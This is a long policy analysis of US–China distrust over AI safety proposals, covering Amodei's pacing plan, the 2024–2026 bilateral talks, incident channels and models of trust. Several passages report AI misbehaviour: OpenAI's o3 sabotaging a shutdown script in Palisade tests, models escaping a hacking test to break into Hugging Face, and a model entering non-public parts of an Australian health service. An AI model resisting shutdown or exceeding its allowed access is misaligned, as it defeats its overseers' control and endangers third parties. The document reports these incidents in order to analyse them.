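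Karpf (2026) is less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that the evaluators, unlike the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, have no government penalties behind them. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. A delay would have been a costly signal of concern.

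The evaluators are even weaker evidence for an official in Beijing. Amodei's example is METR, an American organization, and its access to Anthropic does not let Chinese inspectors see anything. The measures against China cost Anthropic almost nothing, since it does not sell chips and already restricts access to its models in China. In November, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei supported three bills to restrain China on chips and related matters.

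Some of Anthropic's critics want it to go further. Mowshowitz, who fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic, supports the three bills and most of the proposed law. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and says that the company is itself racing towards superintelligence. He finds that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the June warning "absolutely right" and thought that Anthropic had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

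Beijing is right that Amodei wants to slow China, since he says so openly. The evidence that he invented the danger is much weaker. Senior scientists at competing companies signed the July statement, and China's own Foreign Ministry spoke of AI getting out of control three days after the September essay. In the earlier worked example, measures aimed at B lowered B's trust in A much less if sincere rivals would often propose such measures on principle. Amodei gave reasons of principle at length, and Anthropic had published similar ones in May, so the smaller drop in trust seems more accurate here.

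Even if Amodei is sincere, that would not make his terms acceptable to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington threaten trade restrictions until both countries accept limits. The United States could instead offer an incentive, such as access to some chips once inspectors confirmed that Chinese companies were keeping to the agreed pace. Amodei's November essay leaves little room for such an exchange, because he wants the talks to go ahead and the export controls to stay.

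## US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

From the two governments' first talks on AI in 2024, American officials were willing to discuss the dangers with China but would not bargain over chips, which Chinese officials wanted on the agenda. By late 2026 the two sides had agreed on only a few narrow items, and they gave different accounts of the same meetings.

| Meeting | Only in the American account | In both accounts | Only in the Chinese account |
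|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Chinese misuse of AI | The talks were constructive | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Nothing further | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | Agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes | A relationship of "strategic stability" | Nothing further |
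| **Washington, September 2026** | The name "super intelligence" | A dialogue, an exchange in November and a channel for incidents | Nothing further |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI | A general wish to cooperate | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California to start talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

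Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI but would not negotiate over technology restrictions or offer joint research. They also hoped China would match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation firmly objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The delegations announced no agreement. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

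Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met at a summit of Pacific countries in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently. This was a small shift for China, which in September had declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul.

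The statement was a weak signal of good intentions because it demanded little of either leader. The United States had made the same promise in 2022, and a government that let a machine launch its missiles would endanger itself first. The statement also did not define "control". If an AI system sorts the radar data, reports an attack and recommends a launch, a president with six minutes to decide may be in control only formally. Neither government offered the other any way to verify that it was keeping the promise.

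### The gap after Lima

Two weeks after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need and added about 140 companies to its export blacklist. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In August, the two governments had discussed holding a second round of AI talks, but they held none before Biden left office in January 2025.

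In 2025 the United States and China argued mainly over tariffs and China's exports of rare earths. The new US administration also doubted the danger of AI, so it had little to ask China for on the subject. As far as the public record shows, the two governments did not hold another round of AI talks until September 2026, 28 months after they met in Geneva.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern rose in Washington and Beijing after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026. Because such a system can break into foreign networks, each government has reason to worry about accidents in the other's laboratories, even if it doubts every warning about superintelligence.

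### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making the handling of AI more pragmatic. The two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, but Chow noted that they had announced few details by July.

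The US and Chinese accounts of the Beijing summit differed on subjects other than AI. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that the White House had adopted Xi's phrase about "strategic stability". But the White House also reported that the leaders had agreed Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea, and Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. American reports of what Xi agreed to on AI therefore need Chinese confirmation before anyone relies on them.

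By September the two governments had new reasons to distrust each other, including the American accusations of distillation and the quarrel over slowing AI. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Four days later he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described a day of trade talks and mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

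Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, while the officials in New York were also responsible for tariffs. The New York officials could in principle have traded safety measures for market access, the kind of compensation Fearon described. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion did not include chip export controls.

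Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security. He said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal gave both countries the same duties, though he ranked the United States ahead of China when he introduced it. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

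Xi arrived in Washington that week. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi said publicly that day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two statements can be reconciled, since Xi did not ask for any particular limit, but anyone who read only Trump's post would have thought that Xi wanted nothing.

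Two days later both governments announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

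The two governments used different names for the technology they had agreed to discuss. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quoted the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI throughout. The difference matters because the agreement does not define its subject. An American official could later argue that the channel covers only the most advanced systems, and a Chinese official that it covers everything from chatbots to drones.

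Each government also set a limit on what the dialogue could become. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed exchanges with Washington but said that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios was guarding against rules that China and others might write for the United States, while Guo was preserving a role for institutions where China has more support than in talks with the United States alone. Both positions concern the suspicion about shaping standards, and both governments could accept a dialogue that had no power to set them.

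### Shenzhen

In the days before the next summit, the United States took two steps that China could read as attempts to slow it down. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. According to China News Service, when the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning was asked whether that agreement would affect the summit, she repeated China's objection to closed and exclusive circles. She did not threaten to cancel anything and said the two sides were in contact about the meeting.

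Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the annual Pacific summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but also that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. He nevertheless said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, but it did not list any. It also reported that they had discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

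Trump's two positions are compatible because the United States can refuse anything it dislikes in a bilateral arrangement, whereas a global body might adopt rules over its objections. A suspicious reader in Beijing could still see a plan for two powers, one of them stronger, to settle matters without the UN or China's new organization in Shanghai. Developing countries might see it that way too.

Bessent gave the most specific account of the meeting, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". If both governments meant it, the agreement would be much broader than the Lima statement because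 it would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

The Chinese record does not confirm the military agreement Bessent described. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report, says that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Xi's general remarks about human control are consistent with Bessent's account, and Chinese summaries often leave out details. But the White House had reported agreements in May that Beijing did not affirm, and so far the only source for the military agreement is one American official.

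In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also expected the new chip restrictions to limit remote access. The administration therefore combined a safety agreement with measures against China, as Amodei had proposed in September. It did not make the agreement conditional on those measures, so Trump could tighten the chip restrictions while the dialogue continued, and Xi could endorse human control without conceding that they were justified.

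### What existed by December 2026

As far as outsiders could tell, little of this was working. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced the incident channel, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the notification system as something Washington had yet to propose. The leaders had apparently agreed to set up a channel and left its design for later.

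On 10 November Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the dialogue would cover rapid warnings, pre-release checks on advanced models, and human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving a warning. China's summary of the dialogue did not mention pre-release checks. By early December, no public report showed that the November exchange had taken place, apart from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

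### Why the small items survived

| Item | What each country would have to do | Effect on who is ahead | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control of nuclear weapons** | Keep humans in charge of launches | None expected | Both leaders affirmed it in 2024 |
| **AI dialogue** | Send officials | Little | One round in September; no public report of another |
| **Incident channel** | Warn the other about serious incidents | Little | Agreed, with no public threshold or staff |
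| **Humans in military decisions** | Keep a person involved in major operations | Small, unless speed decides battles | Reported by Washington only |
| **Checks before release** | Test models and perhaps delay them | Possibly large | On the American agenda only |
| **Easing chip controls** | Only the United States would act | Large | Washington tightened them instead |
| **Global rules** | Accept rules that others help write | Depends on who drafts them | Washington rejects them |

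The items near the top of the table require the same small steps from both countries and do not change which one is ahead. An official who is certain that the rival wants an advantage can still accept an incident channel, because it gives the rival almost no advantage over his own country. Accepting such a proposal requires much less trust because little is lost if it is insincere. In the terms of the earlier worked example, if B gains 2 from a working channel and loses only 0.2 if A misuses it, B should accept whenever the chance that A is sincere exceeds 9 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the broader proposal.

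Suspicion also determined which subjects the two sides could discuss. China kept its complaint about chips and its preference for the UN, and the United States kept its controls and its aim of staying ahead, so they made progress by leaving these subjects out. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, similarly told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that both sides might want to start trade talks with something relatively easy, such as farm products, which could also build trust for harder subjects like AI and chips. Kydd's model also supports starting with small stakes between distrustful states, but the stakes of an incident channel may be too low for either side to learn much about the other's motives.

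The same duty to report AI incidents can burden the two countries unequally. Staff at the leading American companies may notice when an AI agent misbehaves on the company's servers. Chinese companies often cannot see what users do with their open-weight models, so they would have fewer incidents to report even if those models caused as many. Washington might end up sending most of the warnings and begin to suspect Beijing of withholding some.

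The channel's value depends heavily on how serious an incident must be before a country reports it. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent from country A breaks into a power company in country B. Officials in B first put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent and the chance of an accident at 70 per cent. They expect A to send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, when the warning would be a lie. A warning would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 10 per cent, and silence would raise it to 63 per cent. If A stayed silent only because it thought the incident too minor to report, B would wrongly conclude that an attack was more likely than an accident.

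Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, warned that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack, because the two have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. His model is the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Officials then knew what a missile was, but an AI incident can be harder to classify. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. The incident did not threaten Chinese security, though Chinese officials would presumably want to know about it.

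### Safety work that is hard to read as a bid for advantage

Several researchers have tried to extend the same logic from emergencies to everyday safety work. Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that the United States and China work on AI safety in parallel. Each country would test models and build safeguards at home, under its own laws, and the two would exchange enough information to reassure each other.

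This arrangement avoids much of what makes other proposals suspect. Parallel work sets no common limit, so it cannot lock in either country's lead. Each country decides what burdens to place on its own companies, so neither can use the arrangement to slow the other. There is also no joint institution, so the two countries have no seats or drafting rights to fight over. But neither country is obliged to do the work. If companies in both countries skimp on safety because they fear losing the race, exchanging information might show each government that the other country's companies are doing the same.

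Sharing AI safety techniques with a rival would go a step further, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, point to a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because a bomb set off by a rogue Soviet officer would have been a disaster for Americans too. The locks did not add to a weapon's range or explosive power, but the RAND researchers warn that safety technology is often dual-use.

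The locks show why the warning matters. Leaders who are sure that nobody can fire a weapon without permission may be more willing to spread weapons among forward units or keep them ready for use. Details of a lock's design can also reveal how the weapon works. Washington had given another rival the general idea of the locks, but it did not share the technology itself with China. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration decided against sharing it in the early 1990s because it feared teaching China too much about American weapons.

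The problem is more common in AI, where it is hard to make a model safer without making it more useful. Training a model on human judgements of its answers was partly a safety technique, but it also turned erratic text generators into products that hundreds of millions of people use. An army would value a method that makes an AI agent follow orders reliably. Sharing is easy to justify in Sheehan's example of a technique that adds far more to safety than to capability. It would be much harder to justify for a technique that added equally to both, and there is no agreed way to measure either gain.

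Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, therefore sorted fields of research by the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. Two areas looked comparatively suitable, shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems. Favaro and Clark found verification missing from any plan for a pause, so work on it could be useful later even if neither country now intends to accept limits.

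Negotiators also need to know which subjects both governments already care about. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, in their original languages, for overlap in the risks they describe and the remedies they propose. It found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the involvement of many kinds of organization in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

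A topic that both countries had written about before the talks is harder to dismiss as one side's invention. But similar wording can hide different aims, as it may with "human control", and a country whose documents mention reliability may still not let a rival test for it. The agreements of 2024 and 2026 mostly concern weapons and emergencies, which suggests that fear of a shared disaster brought the governments together more than similar policy language did.

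### Buying time and gathering intelligence

Sceptics reply that even modest talks can serve one side's interests. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argued after the May summit that Xi's framework of strategic stability seemed meant to buy China "more time and strategic space". On this account, Beijing faced economic trouble at home and wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue could help by giving Washington something to lose if relations worsened.

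However, the talks help China only if Washington gives up a measure to keep them going, since time passes whether or not the two governments talk. Washington did not do so in November, when the Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions three days before the leaders met. The two governments had extended their trade truce until January 2027, but more because of tariffs and rare earths than AI. Sceptics have a better case about the future, because an administration that values the dialogue might hesitate to impose its next restriction.

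The suspicion that the talks are used to gather intelligence has unusually direct support from an American who favours them. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She does not speak for the government, and she was probably trying to persuade Americans who see talks as a favour to China. Still, a Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to want China's delegation to say very little.

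Some of that visibility would also ease the security dilemma, but the same report can help both defenders and attackers. If American officials told Beijing exactly how an agent had escaped from a company's servers, Chinese engineers could check their own systems for the same flaw, and Chinese hackers could look for it in other American systems. Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, suggested to EconoTimes that the two countries start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Under the same rule, a first warning could state that an incident had happened, that nobody had intended it, and which systems it might reach, but leave out the method.

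## What the cases share and where they differ

Nine AI proposals and policies from the two countries and their partners are similar enough to compare.

| Proposal and author | What it asked for | Cost to its author | Suspicion raised | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global AI Governance Initiative and world AI organization** (China, 2023–2026) | Equal rights to develop AI, fewer technology barriers, a new organization | Small: aid, and promises nobody checks | Shaping standards | 37 members, without the United States |
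| **Safety summits and testing network** (Britain and partners, from 2023) | Government tests of frontier AI | Moderate: companies submit models voluntarily | Shaping standards | Both countries endorsed two declarations; the network excludes China |
| **Two UN resolutions** (one from each country, 2024) | Safe AI, and help for developing countries | None | Little | Each country co-sponsored the other's |
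| **Human control of nuclear weapons** (United States, 2024) | A promise that humans decide on launches | Almost none | Little | Both presidents affirmed it |
| **Open models** (Chinese companies and officials) | Free sharing of AI | Lost revenue | Shaping standards, through dependence on Chinese models | Wide use abroad |
| **Restricted models** (Anthropic and the US government, 2026) | Keeping the best hacking models with trusted users | Nearly three weeks of sales, for Anthropic | Slowing a competitor | Washington lifted its order after 18 days |
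| **Conditional pause** (Anthropic, June 2026) | A stop if other developers verifiably stop | None until others agree | Freezing a lead, mostly over commercial rivals | No pause |
| **Pacing plan** (Amodei, September 2026) | Slower American progress and tighter controls on China | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Freezing a lead and slowing a competitor | No agreement with China; tighter chip controls |
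| **Incident channel** (United States, September 2026) | Mutual warnings | Small | Little, apart from intelligence gathering | Agreed, with no public threshold or staff |

The two governments fully agreed in only three of the nine cases: the UN resolutions, the promise about nuclear weapons and the incident channel. None of those would change which country is ahead. Critics of China mostly accused it of shaping standards, while critics of the American proposals more often said they would freeze the American lead or slow a competitor. One would expect this difference because the United States leads in frontier AI.

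Neither government offered to make a large sacrifice before the other had acted, so these cases cannot show whether such a sacrifice would overcome the other's distrust. The largest costs in the table fell on companies, and Chinese developers may have given up revenue to win users.

Nine cases are also too few to prove much. Suppose that four of the proposals would have left the ranking unchanged: the three that succeeded and the summits. If three of the nine had succeeded at random, all three would be among those four in 4 of the 84 possible combinations, or about 5 per cent of the time. Counting open models as neutral too would raise the figure to 12 per cent. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but the same two governments were reacting to each other throughout. The table also probably omits some proposals that alarmed nobody, because those get less press.

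### Misreading a rival that wants to be safe

If the security dilemma explains the suspicion, both governments mainly want to be safe and each mistakes the other's precautions for threats. Suspicion should then be strongest where a measure could serve either defence or attack. Mythos Preview fits this prediction well because it can be used for both repair and attack. The incident channel also fits, since it gave neither side much to fear.

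Washington may also have misread China's goals when it feared losing a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. This evidence suggests that the Chinese government was not racing to build AGI.

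Such a fear can help create the race. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. By November Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The companies might have had these ambitions whatever Washington did, but a Chinese government that thinks it is in a race has less reason to restrain them.

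Misreading cannot explain the dispute over chips. Amodei wrote that he wanted to slow China, and his critics in Beijing understood him correctly. Di Dongsheng was just as open about wanting Chinese AI to capture foreign markets, though he was not speaking for his government.

### A real conflict of aims

Realists object that the theory of the security dilemma leaves out the hardest case, a state that wants more than security, such as territory, status, or the power to set rules for others. Reassurance does little to restrain such a state because it was not acting out of fear, and it may treat a concession as an opportunity.

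Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this objection to China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They give two reasons why Beijing would favour AI arms control. First, it intends to cheat. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies complied. Second, China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

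They add that inspectors could not verify a treaty anyway, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that inspectors could count. They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. They want Washington to unilaterally deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

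Some of the record supports American suspicions of China's proposals. China's 2023 initiative would have ended US chip controls in exchange for promises that nobody could check, and China had earlier signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance without changing its conduct.

But if Beijing wanted to slow the leader, we would expect it to ask for slower development, and none of the Chinese proposals in the table does. Xinhua described the purpose of the new organization in Shanghai as helping developing countries speed up their AI development. If Beijing planned to cheat, we would also expect it to welcome the American offers to slow down in 2026. Instead, the Global Times attacked Amodei's plan, and the Foreign Ministry neither accepted nor rejected the idea of pacing. The chip controls in his plan explain part of this reaction, but researchers at Fudan University also criticized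 the June pause, which was not tied to chip controls. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a cheat would dislike the verification those offers required. That is possible, but they also think verification would not work.

The contrast between the two legal systems is also too simple. American law did not stop Trump from withdrawing the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

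The paper contains some evidence of a danger that both countries share. In 79 of 100 test runs by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs after the testers told it to allow the shutdown. (According to a note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the paper's section on these tests, with editing by the authors.) Dodge and Hochberg call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such capability, but want to control it only in China and other adversaries. If systems like these became much stronger and still resisted shutdown, they could also harm a state that wanted to dominate the world.

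Two countries can therefore compete over who leads and still share an interest in not losing control. This account fits the table better than pure misunderstanding or total conflict, since the governments agreed about weapons and emergencies but made no progress on chips. It also means that suspicion of either country's proposal can be right about one clause and wrong about the next. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, openly want "asymmetric advantage for Washington", and a Chinese reader could quote them as proof of what Americans are really after.

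### Who gains from a race

Some people benefit from the idea of a race, whatever the two governments intend. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, who calls it an "open secret" that the way to get something done is to attach the word China to it. In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

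If commercial interest explains the suspicion, companies' statements about China should depend on what they sell, and on chips they do. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Each company presents its preferred policy as the way to keep America ahead.

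Companies do not always get the policies they lobby for. The Commerce Department tightened controls in November 2026 despite opposition from Nvidia and an industry group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic lost government business because it refused the Defense Department's demands.

A financial interest also doesn't show that someone is lying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival was at stake in the race with China. Soon afterwards he started a fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Someone who believed the essay would have made the same investments.

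Some motives for distrust come from China's domestic politics. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. An official with that priority has reason to distrust foreign rules for AI, even rules that would make AI safer.

Domestic politics in one country can also discourage caution in the other. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. In one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first line, which describes a race for "global dominance in AI", and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The officials who wrote the line were presumably thinking of American readers, but it weakened the Chinese experts most likely to support a joint proposal.

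### Suspicion as a bargaining tool

A government may also protest a proposal because it hopes to win a concession for accepting it. Suppose country A proposes a safety agreement that is worth 3 to country B (the numbers here are invented). If B protests first, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting the agreement plus a concession worth 2, a 40 per cent chance of getting the original agreement, and a 20 per cent chance that A walks away. Protesting is then worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.2, slightly more than accepting at once. But if B thinks the agreement would prevent a disaster and values it at 10, protesting is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 10, or 8.8, and B does better to accept at once. A protest is therefore weak evidence that a government doubts the danger.

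If this explanation is right, complaints should come with a demand, and should fade if the other side meets it. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation brought up American restrictions on Chinese AI in a meeting about AI risk, which looks like an opening demand. Treasury Secretary Bessent may be an American example. According to Transformer, he wrote earlier in 2026 that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. By September he was proposing a shared warning system to Beijing. Alternatively, he may have changed his mind, or seen no contradiction, since a warning system doesn't set a standard.

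Later events fit the bargaining explanation less well. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel without any relief from chip controls, and Xi met Trump three days after Washington moved to tighten them again. A government using suspicion to win concessions would probably have held something back, unless it was saving its leverage for tariff negotiations. Bargaining also can't explain suspicion among people who have nothing to trade, such as Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who criticized Anthropic on his personal blog.

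### How far Beijing believes in the danger

A security dilemma over AI safety requires both governments to sincerely want safety, but profit and bargaining could produce the same suspicion even if neither government believed its own warnings.

A government's rules for its own companies are better evidence of what it believes than its speeches, because the rules burden those companies. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. The services must also uphold "core socialist values". The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. They show that Beijing will burden its companies for political control, but reveal little about whether it fears losing control of a model inside a laboratory.

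Senior officials also emphasize political dangers. In a September 2026 essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that he worried that hostile uses of AI could endanger ideological security and expose weaknesses in critical systems. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue system does. These fears are probably sincere, but they overlap only partly with Amodei's. An agreement on cyberattacks would address both governments' concerns more directly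 than one on self-improving AI.

Some Chinese experts share the fear of losing control. Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported that Zeng Yi, who had proposed a network of safety institutes, told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that there has always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction. In January the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, had published a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of its commentators. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) later presented the exchange in English with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. Because the original was published in Chinese for domestic readers, it is hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

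Party publications have not all taken the same position. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find material about the test. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, treated this as evidence that people could lose control of AI. It cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance, and the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. It called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans, but firmly opposed any refusal to develop AI. The writer accepted the danger but also used it against a rival, by blaming the accident on lax American policy.

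A month earlier, Yang Jianlei had argued nearly the opposite in *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*. He described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or judgement of its own, and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgements.

The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* in November, a few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

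People disagree about how much the article reveals about government policy, and some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, *zhìnéng bàofā*, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself without limit. The warning about human survival is clear in either translation. But the article does not call for slower development, and six months earlier *Qiushi* had printed a piece by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy, which cited Xi's view that accelerating AI development is a strategic question for China. Together, the two articles show what officials can now say in public, but not which view will prevail when safety and speed conflict.

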